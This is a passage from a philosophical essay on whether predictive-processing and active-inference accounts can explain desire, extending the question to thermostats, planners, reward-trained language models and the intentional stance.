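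Klein gives the example of a parent offering one food after another to a toddler who only says no. If there are 20 foods and the toddler would accept just one, the parent needs 10.5 offers on average. A toddler who could name the food would convey the answer in 4.3 bits of information, or about four or five yes-or-no answers. The brain could avoid the delay by passing up the full difference between its guess and reality, but that signal takes as much capacity as the facts themselves. Klein accepts that predictive models work well for particular functions, such as early vision and the control of movement. His argument is strong against a brain whose only signal is prediction error, but weaker against a planner that compares policies before acting.

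### Reaching for a mug

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press find the same difficulty in very simple actions. According to active inference, someone who reaches for a mug predicts the sensations of a hand that is already holding it, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction comes true. At first the prediction conflicts with sensory signals, so the brain has to reduce the precision of those signals to avoid revising the prediction.

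Suppose the mug is 30 cm from the hand, and the brain gives a weight of 0.9 to its prediction that the hand is at the mug and 0.1 to the senses. Before the hand moves, the brain estimates that it has already moved 27 cm. If someone bumps the arm and pushes the hand back 5 cm, the estimate changes by only half a centimetre. But people notice such bumps and correct their reach midway. Yon and colleagues point out that precision is zero-sum, so a prediction firm enough to act as a desire is too firm to act as a belief about where the hand is. One state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be on the mug.

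They claim only that some level of the brain must keep the two apart, not that every level does. Their clinical examples support this. People with addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel driven to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect. A defender of the single state could say that these people have two predictions at different levels, a bodily prediction that they will take the drug and a more reflective one that they won't enjoy it. That may be right, but then one prediction moves the person and the other only informs them, which is close to what a Humean means by a desire and a belief.

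Yon and colleagues suggest that the distinction between beliefs and desires could return through *deep temporal models*, in which an agent has separate predictions about the world and about the actions it might take. They would welcome this, but think it would imply a real difference between animals, which predict their futures, and simpler systems such as viruses, which don't. The hope of explaining both with one principle would then be only partly met.

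### The contaminated water

Klein's most precise objection, in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), starts from David Lewis's claim that "any values can go with any credences", meaning that someone can want anything whatever she believes about the world. Klein uses this independence to pose a dilemma, which Junker and colleagues explain with the case of a thirsty person. If she drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water", the prediction has to resist revision, or she could deal with thirst by ceasing to expect water. But she ought to revise the prediction when she learns that the water is contaminated.

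Suppose a person's desire to drink is a prediction that she drinks when thirsty, and that she remembers being thirsty 100 times and drinking on 99 of them. The prediction has a probability of 0.99. She then gets lost in a desert and is thirsty 100 more times without drinking. Bayesian updating lowers the probability to 99/200, or 0.495, which weakens her drive to find water when she needs it most. We could prevent this by making the prediction as firm as if it rested on 100 million occasions. The probability would then stay at 0.99 in the desert, but it would also stay there when she read a sign on the tap saying the water was poisonous, and she would keep drinking.

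The theorist could add an exception, making the prediction "unless the water is contaminated, I drink when I'm thirsty". Sun and Firestone mention that religious fasts and hunger strikes would need exceptions too, and the list has no obvious end. Nobody is born knowing about fasting, so they ask how the exceptions got into a prediction that nobody can revise. They add that a prediction with enough exceptions only describes, after the fact, what people do.

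Junker and colleagues think a Humean can explain this more easily. The person keeps her other beliefs and changes a desire, so that she now prefers bottled drinks to tap water. But she may not need to change a desire either. She presumably wanted to avoid illness all along, and has now learned that this water causes it.

An active inference agent that scores policies can handle the case in the same way. Suppose it assigns preferred probabilities of 0.9 to having quenched its thirst, 0.09 to being thirsty and 0.01 to being ill. While it believes that the water is clean, drinking has an expected free energy (G) of 0.105 and not drinking has 2.41, so it drinks with probability 0.91. Once it believes that the water causes illness, the G of drinking rises to 4.61 and the probability of drinking drops to 0.1, although its preferences haven't changed. The contaminated water is therefore a strong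 objection to an agent driven by a fixed prediction that it will drink, but a weak one to an agent with fixed preferences over outcomes.

A harder case for the second agent is someone whose preference itself changes. She gets ill once and from then on can't stand the taste of tap water, even when she knows it's clean.

### One construct with two roles

Clark answers these objections by arguing that a single construct plays the role of both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues describe a desire on his account as a *counterfactual prediction*, a prediction of what we would observe if we acted. How strongly it motivates us depends on its precision relative to other predictions. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that a state's direction of fit can change. A child's view of herself as a brilliant mathematician may work as a goal until her results disappoint her. If she then lowers her expectations,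 the same state becomes more like a belief.

On this view, a hunger striker's social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than her body's expectation of food. Van de Cruys and colleagues partly explain where precision comes from. Some bodily predictions have it from birth, others gain it through repetition, and people also pick up goals from their parents and peers. The model also includes expectations about when to act and when to revise the prediction if it fails.

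This meets half of Klein's dilemma, because it lets a prediction resist revision on one occasion and be revised on another. The account still needs a rule for telling these occasions apart. Junker and colleagues warn against imagining a person who turns precision up or down as she sees fit, since that puts a second agent, with its own desires, inside the first. The rule would have to make the thirsty person give up her prediction when the water turns out to be harmful, but not when it's merely hard to find. It's difficult to see how it could do this without some record of which outcomes are good for her.

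Junker and colleagues also test the single construct on ties. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands midway between two equally attractive bales of hay. If its desires are predictions, it predicts eating on the left and eating on the right, with equal precision. If it combined the two by a weighted average, as the brain combines a prediction with a signal in the mug example, it would predict standing where it is. A richer model could keep the two predictions separate, but it would still need something to choose between them.

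A defender of active inference can say that some deeper prior always makes one option slightly more precise. Junker and colleagues object that this denies that ties exist. They also object that it infers an agent's preferences from its choices, which rules out acting against one's strongest desire. They likewise reject the suggestion that random noise breaks the tie, because the options would then no longer be equal. This last objection seems hasty, since noise can decide which bale of hay Buridan's donkey walks to without making that bale any better, just as a softmax policy picks each of two equal options half the time.

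Ties give the Humean little advantage. A donkey that believes both bales are edible and wants both equally has no more reason to go left than right, which is why the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people also need intentions, a third kind of state that can settle a matter arbitrarily. If Buridan's ass shows that one construct is too few, the same reasoning may show that belief and desire together are too few.

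Predictions that people hope won't come true are a better test. In an example from Sun and Firestone's second letter, someone going out for the evening knows himself well enough to predict that he will drink too much, so he asks his friends to keep an eye on him and takes less cash. If confident predictions made themselves come true, his prediction should make him drink more, and an investor who expects a crash should help to cause one.

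Van de Cruys and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that precise *proprioceptive* predictions, those about the position and movement of the body, are especially able to engage action. An investor's forecast of a crash isn't a prediction about her muscles, so it needn't move them. But drinking too much does involve lifting a glass, and the man at the bar must be able to forecast lifting it without the forecast moving his arm. If his brain separates predictions that only inform him from predictions that move him, it has a distinction much like the one between beliefs and desires, and the remaining disagreement with the Humean is largely about names. In *Extending the predictive mind*, Clark says that the brain may select actions and policies in light of what would follow from each, which goes some way towards comparing options before acting.

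### An agent that prefers red in a blue world

Junker and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from treating two theories as one. In *optimistic* predictive processing, an agent acts because it holds a precise prediction of a good outcome and doesn't revise it. Friston's 2009 car, which expected to roll up the hill, works this way. In *preference* predictive processing, which they date to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, the agent compares policies by their expected free energy. Klein's dilemma, the dark room and the problem of perceiving while acting all apply to the optimistic theory. The preference theory avoids many of these problems, they argue, because it implicitly reintroduces desires.

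Junker and colleagues give two reasons for treating the prior preferences in the array C as the agent's desires. First, the agent judges policies against C, and a policy becomes more probable the closer its expected outcomes are to C. Second, C is independent of the agent's beliefs about how the world works, which are in the arrays A and B. When the agent learns about its surroundings, A and B change but C does not.

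Their example is an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue, with preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, and lives in an entirely blue world without knowing it at first. It starts with one count for each colour in every place, so it expects red and blue with equal probability. An unvisited place has a G of 1.01, which is the negative expected log preference of 1.20 minus 0.19 for the chance to learn. After the agent has seen blue 98 times in one place, the probability of blue there is 0.99 and G is about 2.28. So it moves somewhere new, finds blue again, and eventually gives every place the same bad score.

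At that point, the agent's predictions give blue a probability of 0.99, while its preferences give red a probability of 0.9. A single coherent forecast over the two colours can't include both numbers, because they add up to more than 1. We would ordinarily say that the agent knows its world is blue and wants it to be red.

An optimistic agent can't be in that position, because it has only one distribution. If its expectation of red is fixed at 0.9, its surprise is 2.3 nats every time it sees blue, and it never learns what colour its world is. If it can revise the expectation, and holds it as firmly as if it had seen red nine times and blue once, then after 90 sightings of blue it expects red with a probability of 0.09. Its belief is now accurate, but it no longer wants red.

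Advocates of active inference often describe C as a belief too. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston explains an agent's preference for a course of action as a belief about what it expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here is a technical term for any probability distribution, and that a distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. Since the agent uses C to change the world and never to describe it, C functions as a desire even if it is called a belief. Ryan Smith and others argued similarly in 2022 that some terms in expected free energy play the role of desires in everyday psychology.

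A critic could still say that C is the agent's belief about what creatures like it observe. In that case evidence should count for or against C, and an agent that has looked everywhere and seen only blue should conclude that creatures like it observe blue. Whether C is a belief therefore depends on how the agent learns it, which most papers about expected free energy say little about.

### Learning to like the hole in the ice

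Sajid and colleagues are an exception. Their reward-free Frozen Lake agent, which came to prefer the outcomes it could reach, first learned only which observations belong to which place. They then stopped that learning and let the agent learn preferences. It started with the same count for every outcome and added to the counts of those it observed. Some agents came to seek the Frisbee, the player's usual goal, and others came to seek holes.

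A few chance visits can create a preference. If the hole and the Frisbee each start with one count, and the agent by chance falls into the hole six times and finds the Frisbee twice, its preference for the hole is 7/10. If it then chooses by softmax with a precision of 1, it heads for the hole 70% of the time and adds to the hole's count whenever it gets there. The agent's final preference for the hole is as arbitrary as the groundless habits in the two-lever example, which came from the same rule applied to the prior over policies instead of to C.

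Junker and colleagues illustrate the rule with a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random from a menu he can't read. By chance he has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he must be someone who likes spaghetti, and eats it happily for the rest of his life. They object that people don't usually learn what they like by counting how often they have had it. One bite can be enough, people can tire of a favourite dish, and they don't need practice to dislike pain.

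The rule can be defended on the grounds that nothing in the agent marks the hole as bad; only the game's designer thinks it is. If an agent has no needs, preferring the familiar at least makes its future easier to predict. Van de Cruys and colleagues also point out that we often infer our values from our own decisions, and most people can probably remember discovering a taste this way. But animals do have needs, and an animal that learned to like falling through ice would soon die.

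Klein's dilemma now applies to the preference theory too. If the agent updates C by Bayes' rule from the same observations it uses to learn about the world, C and its forecasts will converge. The lover of red, which starts with preference counts of nine for red and one for blue, would give red a preferred probability of only 0.09 after seeing blue 90 times, the same as the optimistic agent. Its preferences would still have their own array, but they would no longer be independent of its forecasts.

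The contaminated water example seems a bigger problem under this rule. Suppose the thirsty agent's preferences come from 90 counts for quenched thirst, nine for being thirsty and one for being ill. If it drinks from a bad tap and falls ill ten times, the count for illness rises to 11 out of 110, and its preference for illness rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Each bout of illness has made being ill more attractive to it. By contrast, the person who can't stand tap water learned to dislike it after one bad experience.

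The alternative is to let C change for a different reason than A and B do. Besides observing an outcome, the agent then needs a signal of whether the outcome was good or bad, which is called reward in reinforcement learning. Junker and colleagues think the only thing stopping advocates of active inference from borrowing such a mechanism is the ambition to explain the whole mind with prior beliefs and Bayesian updating.

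Van de Cruys and colleagues hint at a compromise by suggesting that agents adopt goals more readily when they are reducing prediction error faster than expected. A drink that relieved thirst unusually well would become more attractive, but one that made the drinker ill wouldn't, however often she drank it. Van de Cruys's earlier *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* grounds reward and motivation in homeostasis, the body's regulation of its temperature, water and so on. But this works only if the bodily expectations don't themselves adapt to experience, because a body that got used to dehydration would no longer register a drink as an improvement. Expectations that didn't adapt would guide choices without following the evidence, so they would pass both of Junker and colleagues' tests for a desire.

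### Desire as the way the world looks

Other philosophers think the argument should not start by looking for desires among the items stored in the head. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) ask whether the dark-room problem is itself a legacy of cognitivism, which treats the mind as a processor of internal representations. *Ecological-enactive* accounts start instead from how a living body skilfully interacts with its surroundings.

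Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) develop such an account in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*. They call the predictions that the hierarchy prioritizes *first priors*. They argue that feelings help the agent make sense of its situation in light of these priors, and in doing so change how precise it expects its other predictions to be. The result is less a list of wants than a way of seeing the surroundings as a field of *affordances*, or possibilities for action, some more inviting than others. On the same street, someone who skipped lunch notices the bakery, while someone with a toothache notices the dentist's sign.

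This suggests how precision could be adjusted without an inner agent, since feelings respond to how things are going for the creature. It also describes what wanting feels like better than a table of preferences does. But it seems less successful at replacing desires. Feelings that track how well things are going carry much the same information as a reward signal, and the first priors already have priority before any feeling arises, so one could reasonably call those priors the creature's basic desires.

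The preprint *Born to Act* stays within active inference and argues that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary. It defines desire as an inference in several stages. The agent first infers its general emotional state, or *affective charge*, and works down to the precision of particular action policies. The preprint attributes this process to four large brain networks acting together. *Deferred action* is central to the account because an agent that holds back has time to become aware of its own states over shorter and longer periods.

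*Born to Act* treats obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression as malfunctions of desire and deferred action, and concludes that people subjectively desire these conditions despite the suffering they cause. Many patients would surely dispute that. Yon and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients feel an urge to act while believing the action is useless. Misplaced precision on a policy may well explain the urge, but the patient still holds the belief, and a theory that doesn't separate beliefs from desires has to account for both.

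Precision also seems to explain the strength of a desire better than its object, because it multiplies the scores of all policies by the same factor. Once the lover of red has found a red place and can go either there or back to a blue one, it chooses red with probability 0.9 at a precision of 1 and 0.99 at a precision of 2. As precision falls towards zero, the probability falls towards 0.5 and the agent chooses almost at random, which may be a fair picture of apathy. But no positive precision makes this agent prefer blue, because what it prefers depends on C.

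## What the account says about machines

If a goal is a prior expectation, we can look for such an expectation in any machine and ask whether finding one is a reason to say the machine wants something. The simplest candidate is a thermostat's set temperature.

### The number on the thermostat

A household thermostat may just switch the heating on and off. Most industrial controllers use a finer method called *PID control* (proportional, integral and derivative), which the review *Predictive Coding* (2021) calls ideal for simple regulators such as thermostats and motors. The controller computes an error, the target value minus the measured one. Its output is the sum of the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the speed at which the error is changing, each multiplied by a number called a gain. The accumulated error term corrects for a steady disturbance such as an open window, and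 the speed term damps oscillations.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derive this method from free-energy minimisation. In their controller's generative model, the sensor reading is the true temperature plus noise, and the true temperature returns to a value η by itself. They make this return extremely fast and give the sensor a low precision, so the controller's best estimate of the temperature settles at η whatever the sensor reads. Changing the estimate can't remove the remaining prediction error, so the controller has to act. If its actions raise the reading in a simple linear way, its output a changes at the rate

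da/dt = π(η − o) + π′(η′ − o′) + π″(η″ − o″)

Here o is the reading, o′ and o″ are its speed and acceleration, η′ and η″ are the expected values of o′ and o″, and each π is a precision. This is a standard form of PID control, with the precisions as its gains.

Suppose the target is 23 °C, the expected speed is zero, π is 0.1, π′ is 0.4 and the last term is absent. If the room is at 20 °C and warming by half a degree a minute, the rate is 0.1 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the controller turns the heating up. At 22 °C, with the room warming at the same speed, the rate is −0.1, so the controller turns the heating down before the room reaches the target. Baltieri and Buckley simulated a car's cruise control built this way. When a force such as wind slowed or pushed the car, the car soon returned to its target speed of 10 km/h, although the controller's model did not include wind.

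They call η the agent's desire, but the derivation also makes η its belief about the temperature. If someone turns the dial down to 18 °C, the controller's estimate of the room's temperature drops to 18 °C as well. As with the stubborn agent at the radiator, one expectation serves as both belief and desire. An engineer would more naturally say that the reading records how warm the room is and that the target is the temperature the controller is meant to maintain. The equation contains only the difference between the reading and the target, so it fits either description.

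The Watt governor does a similar job for a steam engine, without a sensor or computer. Two metal balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage closes the steam valve. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used it as his model of a system that regulates itself well without representing anything.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote a generative model for the Watt governor in which the governor observes the angle of its arms and expects a particular angle. They assume that the modelled angle returns to its expected value extremely fast, and that the precision of the observation is inversely proportional to the inertia of the engine's flywheel. Minimising free energy then gives the textbook equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state.

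Baltieri and colleagues warn against taking this literally. The noise terms and the rate of return are not parts that someone could find by taking a governor apart, and they call looking for them a category mistake. The model is an observer's description of the governor. They add that an observer could equally well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The choice of goal is almost as arbitrary. In their description the governor holds its arms at a steady angle, while engineers usually say that it holds the engine at a steady speed. The equations are consistent with either goal, because each speed corresponds to one angle.

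If having a set point that we can write as a prior expectation is enough for wanting, then engine governors want things, and wanting requires very little. If it isn't enough, the formalism of active inference alone doesn't distinguish machines that want things from machines that don't.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary, suggests distinguishing between being a model and having one. A governor *is* a model of its environment from an observer's perspective, while a brain that uses a generative model to predict its input *has* one. We are justified in saying that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to testable predictions we wouldn't otherwise have made. It leads to none for the governor, because the mechanical equations already predict everything the governor does.

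### A planner with its preferences in a file

A program that scores policies by expected free energy has a model in this sense, because it uses the arrays A and B to work out where each policy would lead. Anyone can also see the two marks of a desire in its code, which judges policies against C and does not change C as it learns. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a chess player who picks a move because she would like her opponent's position to crumble.

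When a heater breaks, a thermostat keeps signalling the heater to turn on, whereas a planner can switch to another source of heat. Suppose a planner's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a warm room, and it can either switch on a heater, which works 95% of the time, or light a stove, which works 60% of the time. It can always tell whether the room is warm. The expected free energy is 0.017 for the heater and 0.311 for the stove, so the planner lights the stove with probability 0.43. Learning that the heater is broken and works only 5% of the time changes the planner's forecast but not its goal. The heater's expected free energy rises to 1.99, and the probability of lighting the stove rises to 0.84.

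Where a goal comes from seems a poor test of whether a system has it, since nobody chooses to be thirsty. This weakens the objection that the goal is really the programmer's because the programmer typed C into a file. The objection does have some support, since Friston and colleagues describe preferences as reflecting the outcomes characteristic of a system, and a program's designer largely decides what those are. The planner's simplicity is more troubling. It fits in a few lines of code, has two outcomes and two policies, and is not harmed if the room stays cold. Someone who finds it absurd to say that a governor wants a steady speed may find it only slightly less absurd to say that this planner wants a warm room.

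### Asking for a high score

Some machines have no C to inspect. The *decision transformer*, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a neural network trained on recordings of games or movements. Its designers label each step of a recording with the total reward still to come, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from that number and the recent states. A user then enters a high number, and the network acts by predicting the actions that would go with it. It doesn't learn values with Q-learning or search through possible futures.

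For a game-playing network that takes a target score from its user, the nearest thing to a preferred prediction is that score. The score guides action and stays separate from what the network has learned about the game. But the network doesn't compare options against the score, and if the user enters a low one, it predicts a bad player's moves just as readily. The network seems closer to following an instruction than to wanting a good result.

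The requested score can also mislead. Suppose half of the recorded players chose the gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and half chose a safe reward of 1. Every player who got 3 had gambled, so a network asked for 3 always gambles and earns 0.9 on average. Asked for 1, it takes the safe option and earns 1. Asked for 0, it gambles again, because only gamblers ended up with nothing. Its choices are therefore the same whether it is asked for the best score or the worst. This is the optimistic inference described in the section on control as inference, but conditioned on a score instead of an optimality variable.

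### Reward as evidence about text

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. To turn one into an assistant, developers usually train it further on rewards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score serves as the reward. The training objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model:

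average reward − β D[ new model ‖ original model ]

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible new model is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp( reward / β )

The original model is the prior, and the exponentiated reward is the likelihood. This is control as inference with a temperature β and a non-uniform prior.

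Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8. The first has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The first answer's weight is 0.2 × e² = 1.478 and the second's is 0.8, so the new model gives the rewarded answer with probability 1.478/2.278, or 0.65. Its objective is 0.412. A model that always gave the rewarded answer would score only 0.195, because the penalty for moving so far outweighs the extra reward. That is slightly worse than the 0.2 from leaving the original model alone. The temperature decides how much the reward counts:

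| Temperature β | Probability of the rewarded answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.23 |

Without the penalty, a model that fully maximises reward gives only the highest-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and cite translation, summarisation and dialogue systems that lost fluency or variety when researchers trained them on reward alone. They point out that even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, since we don't want a model that can write only the best text. They also cite methods that reduce a divergence without maximising reward and work about as well, and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. That conclusion seems a little strong, because the reward still determines which answers gain probability.

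Before the extra training, 0.2 was a forecast, accurate if 20% of such texts continued that way. After it, 0.65 mostly determines what the model itself writes instead of forecasting what other people write, so its direction of fit has shifted towards that of a desire. But the model has no separate array of preferences. Someone who has both models and knows β can recover the difference in reward, because the log odds of the two answers have moved by 2, and multiplying that by β = 0.5 gives 1. The new model alone isn't enough, because an original model that had seen the answer in 65% of texts and had never received a reward would behave the same way.

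Korbak and colleagues note that filtering a model's answers is another way to sample from the posterior, so a filter can produce the same probabilities without changing the network. In the example, a filter that passes every rewarded answer and 13.5% of the others also yields the rewarded answer 65% of the time. If we say that the trained model wants to give this answer, we have to decide whether the original model plus its filter wants to as well.

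The equivalence holds exactly only when developers use this penalty and train until the objective can't improve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the original. The two methods always give the same result when there are only two possible answers, because only one model that favours the rewarded answer lies at each distance, but they can differ when there are more. Recipes for training models on long reasoning problems have since moved further from the formula. DAPO, an open recipe from 2025, omits the penalty because these models are meant to end up far from where they started.

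*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again for agents that take many steps, with a whole trajectory in place of a single answer. The earlier problem with chance can return here, because a trajectory may include random responses from the outside world, whose odds the agent can't change. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their full training objectives, so it's unclear how closely today's assistants fit the Bayesian picture. That picture probably describes the models of 2022 better than the reasoning models that followed.

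### When a predictor meets its own predictions

A language model might also come to have preferred predictions by means other than reward. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as unusual active inference agents. Like a brain in that theory, a language model has a generative model and learns by reducing prediction error. Its outputs also affect the world, since people publish its text, follow its plans and pick up its ideas. It mostly lacks a way to perceive the effects of its actions, because developers train a new generation only occasionally and little of what the old one did reaches it.

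Kulveit and colleagues expect this loop to close in some of the following ways, which they list from loosest to tightest:

1. Text that a model wrote ends up on the internet and in the training data of the next model.
2. Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune its later versions.
3. A model learns continuously from its own outputs and its users' responses.

They predict that a tighter loop would make models more agentic, with a drive to change the world to fit their predictions even if nobody tried to give them one. They also expect it to make models more self-aware. They compare the model to a person whose only senses are dozens of security cameras. The person could search the screens for someone with the right hair colour, but it would be quicker to wave a hand and see which figure moves.

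The prediction about self-awareness seems the safer of the two. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 50% of the places where it would fit, and a model predicts it in 60%. If the model writes half of the next training data, the phrase appears in 55% of those places, and the next model predicts 55%. The text and the prediction have moved towards each other. If people's habits don't change, the following model predicts 52.5%, and the gap between the models and people keeps halving. Ordinary training doesn't give any prediction the high precision that would protect it from revision, and it doesn't reward a model for making its training text easier to predict. A closed loop can therefore spread a model's habits without giving it anything that works as a goal. A drive would need something to hold the prediction in place, such as a reward for being right about the future, or developers selecting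 models whose predictions came true.

Pezzulo and others object that living things learn their models by acting with a purpose, which gives them a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues think tighter feedback will mostly remove this difference between living things and machines. They may be right about the learning. But whether an agent learns what happened is a separate question from whether it matters to the agent, as it was for the lover of red in a blue world.

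### How many goals fit one machine

Even if we can't look inside a machine, we can ask which goals would explain its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Several researchers have tried to make the idea precise.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) starts from a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs. An interpretation of the machine as solving a POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process) assigns each internal state a belief about some hidden state of the world, and gives the machine a reward to pursue. When an input changes the internal state, the assigned belief must change as Bayes' rule requires, and every output must be the best action given that belief and reward. Biehl and Virgo ascribe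 only goals, not desires. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so a machine with a wrong model of its surroundings can still count as a rational agent.

A thermostat that remembers only its last reading, and heats when that reading was "cold", passes both tests. One interpretation is that it wants a warm room, believes that a warm room almost always stays warm, and wants to avoid the small cost of heating. Another interpretation that passes is that it wants the temperature to keep changing, and believes that the room almost always turns cold as soon as the heating is off. It should then heat a cold room and leave a warm one unheated, which is what it does. We can't tell which interpretation is right by examining the thermostat. We might be able to by examining the room, if we assume that the thermostat's beliefs are true, but the two tests don't require them to be.

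McGregor, timorl and Virgo find the same looseness in general in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the formal treatment. Looking only at a system's outward behaviour, they attribute to it a view of its environment and a success event that it tries to bring about at least once. They prove that every system has some such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is optimal if success comes whatever the system does. They consider the variety of interpretations a strength because it reflects Dennett's view that an observer chooses to take the intentional stance.

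Their framework also shows how closely beliefs and goals are tied together in behaviour. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. An agent succeeds if it ever opens the correct door, but it gets no sign of success. It opens the left door. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the prize is still equally likely to have been behind either door, because the agent has observed nothing new. But its next choice matters only if the left door was wrong, so it should open the right door, as though it were now certain that the prize was there. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs *value-laden filtering*. They prove that one can always attribute beliefs that change in this way to an agent that behaves optimally and has unlimited memory and reasoning.

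They also prove that a description in terms of goals and beliefs can single out a system's behaviour as the only optimal one exactly when the system is deterministic. An optimal agent with unlimited memory chooses at random only between options that are equally good. The lover of red, which chooses a red place over a blue one 90% of the time, would therefore count as indifferent between them. This is a problem for both control as inference and active inference, whose agents normally choose by softmax. Similarly, a language model that draws its answers at random has no goal that singles out its behaviour, but it gains one if its operator makes it always give its most probable answer. Few people would think this setting creates a desire, so the condition seems to capture how precisely we can describe a goal rather than whether the system has one.

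### Reading desires into language models

Philosophers who ascribe desires to present systems usually don't require that description to be the only one that fits. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers *language agents*, programs that use a language model to plan and act and keep a record of events. On a *dispositionalist* view, such an agent has beliefs and desires if it is disposed to behave overall like a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. *Interpretationists* such as Dennett and Donald Davidson ask whether we can interpret its behaviour, including what it writes, as rational given certain beliefs and desires. In one example, an agent has many conversations over a day, and a party gradually takes shape. Little would unify the conversations or explain the party without the goal of holding one.

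This is a stronger case than the thermostat's. The goal explains many different actions, and someone could test it by cancelling the venue and seeing whether the agent looks for another. A rival interpretation, such as a fondness for talking, would predict the conversations but not the search for a new venue. An interpretationist can accept that some rival interpretations survive every test, since we can often explain a friend's behaviour in more than one way too. The agent's plan is also in its written record, separate from its notes about what has happened. The plan could therefore have both marks of a desire, provided that the network uses it to choose the agent's actions.

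A sceptic can reply that people are badly placed to judge whether machines want anything. Macrine (2026) argues that throughout human evolution, only living bodies that maintained themselves, could come to harm and persisted through time could converse fluently. In her account, language models are the first things to converse fluently without any of these traits, so people see wants and intentions in them even when they know better. She predicts that this reaction will depend on how a system talks and not on what its users believe about it. She concludes that better interfaces would correct the misunderstanding, but educating users would not.

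The hypothesis would explain why we see desires in language models whether or not they have any, so it can't show by itself that they have none. To show that, one must also claim that wanting requires a vulnerable body that maintains itself. This claim fits the original motivation of active inference, in which an animal's deepest expectations are the ones that keep it alive. If it is true, the governor, the planner and the language model all lack desires. But it may be too strict, because people want many things that do nothing to keep them alive. It also isn't clear why a planner that protected its own battery would want a full charge while one that protected a greenhouse wouldn't want the plants to live.

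A realist holds that the question has an answer inside the machine, whatever we feel when talking to it. For a language model trained on rewards, one test would be to separate what it expects from what it does. In the worked example, training raised the probability of the rewarded answer from 0.2 to 0.65. A researcher could ask the trained model how often other writers would give that answer. If its estimate stayed near 0.2, the forecast would be unchanged and something else would be driving the model's choice, as a Humean would expect of a desire. If the estimate also rose to 0.65, training would have changed a single expectation that both forecasts the answer and drives the choice, as in the thermostat whose dial also sets its estimate of the room's temperature. The researcher would have to repeat the test with many kinds of question, because training on rewards can also change how a model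 answers questions about other people.

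## What the framework explains and what could refute it

If a trained language model turned out to keep its predictions of what other writers will say separate from its own choice of words, that would count against one description of that model. It would have little bearing on whether brains use active inference, and none on the free-energy principle. Supporters and critics often use one name for all three, although different evidence bears on each. A *process theory* here means a hypothesis about the steps a system takes when it perceives or acts.

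| | What it claims | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The free-energy principle | one can describe any system that persists as minimising variational free energy | an error in the derivation, or assumptions that few real systems meet |
| A process theory, such as predictive coding or planning with G | brains work by this procedure | behaviour or neural activity that the procedure can't produce |
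| A fitted model | this person chooses by this procedure, with these preferences | wrong predictions of new choices, or a rival model that predicts them better |

*The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) gives an example of the confusion. An earlier critic, Sims, had listed among the predictions of the free-energy principle that the brain has more connections running down the cortical hierarchy than up it. But that prediction belongs to predictive coding, the process theory in which higher levels send down predictions and lower levels send up errors. If anatomists found the opposite ratio, it would be evidence against predictive coding but not against the principle.

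### It drank because it expected to drink

Any theory that infers preferences from the behaviour it is meant to explain is open to the charge of emptiness. Suppose a rat can drink from either of two identical bottles and chooses the left one 80 times out of 100. A modeller can reproduce this exactly by giving the left bottle a preference of 0.8 and using a softmax with a precision of 1. If the rat had chosen the left bottle 20 times, a preference of 0.2 would have worked just as well. Saying that the rat drank from the left because it expected to drink from the left therefore only restates the count.

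In his forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes calls the principle "an unfalsifiable tautology" and adds that its proponents agree. He doesn't make this objection to a more specific hypothesis about the cortex and thalamus, because that hypothesis might be false. One commenter accepts the word "tautology" but compares the principle to Noether's theorem, which derives conserved quantities in physics from symmetries. The commenter also accepts that even a rock "learns", since its temperature is an inference about the temperature around it, but insists that active inference as a process theory is far from a tautology. That seems right, though it doesn't make the rat's fitted preference any less empty.

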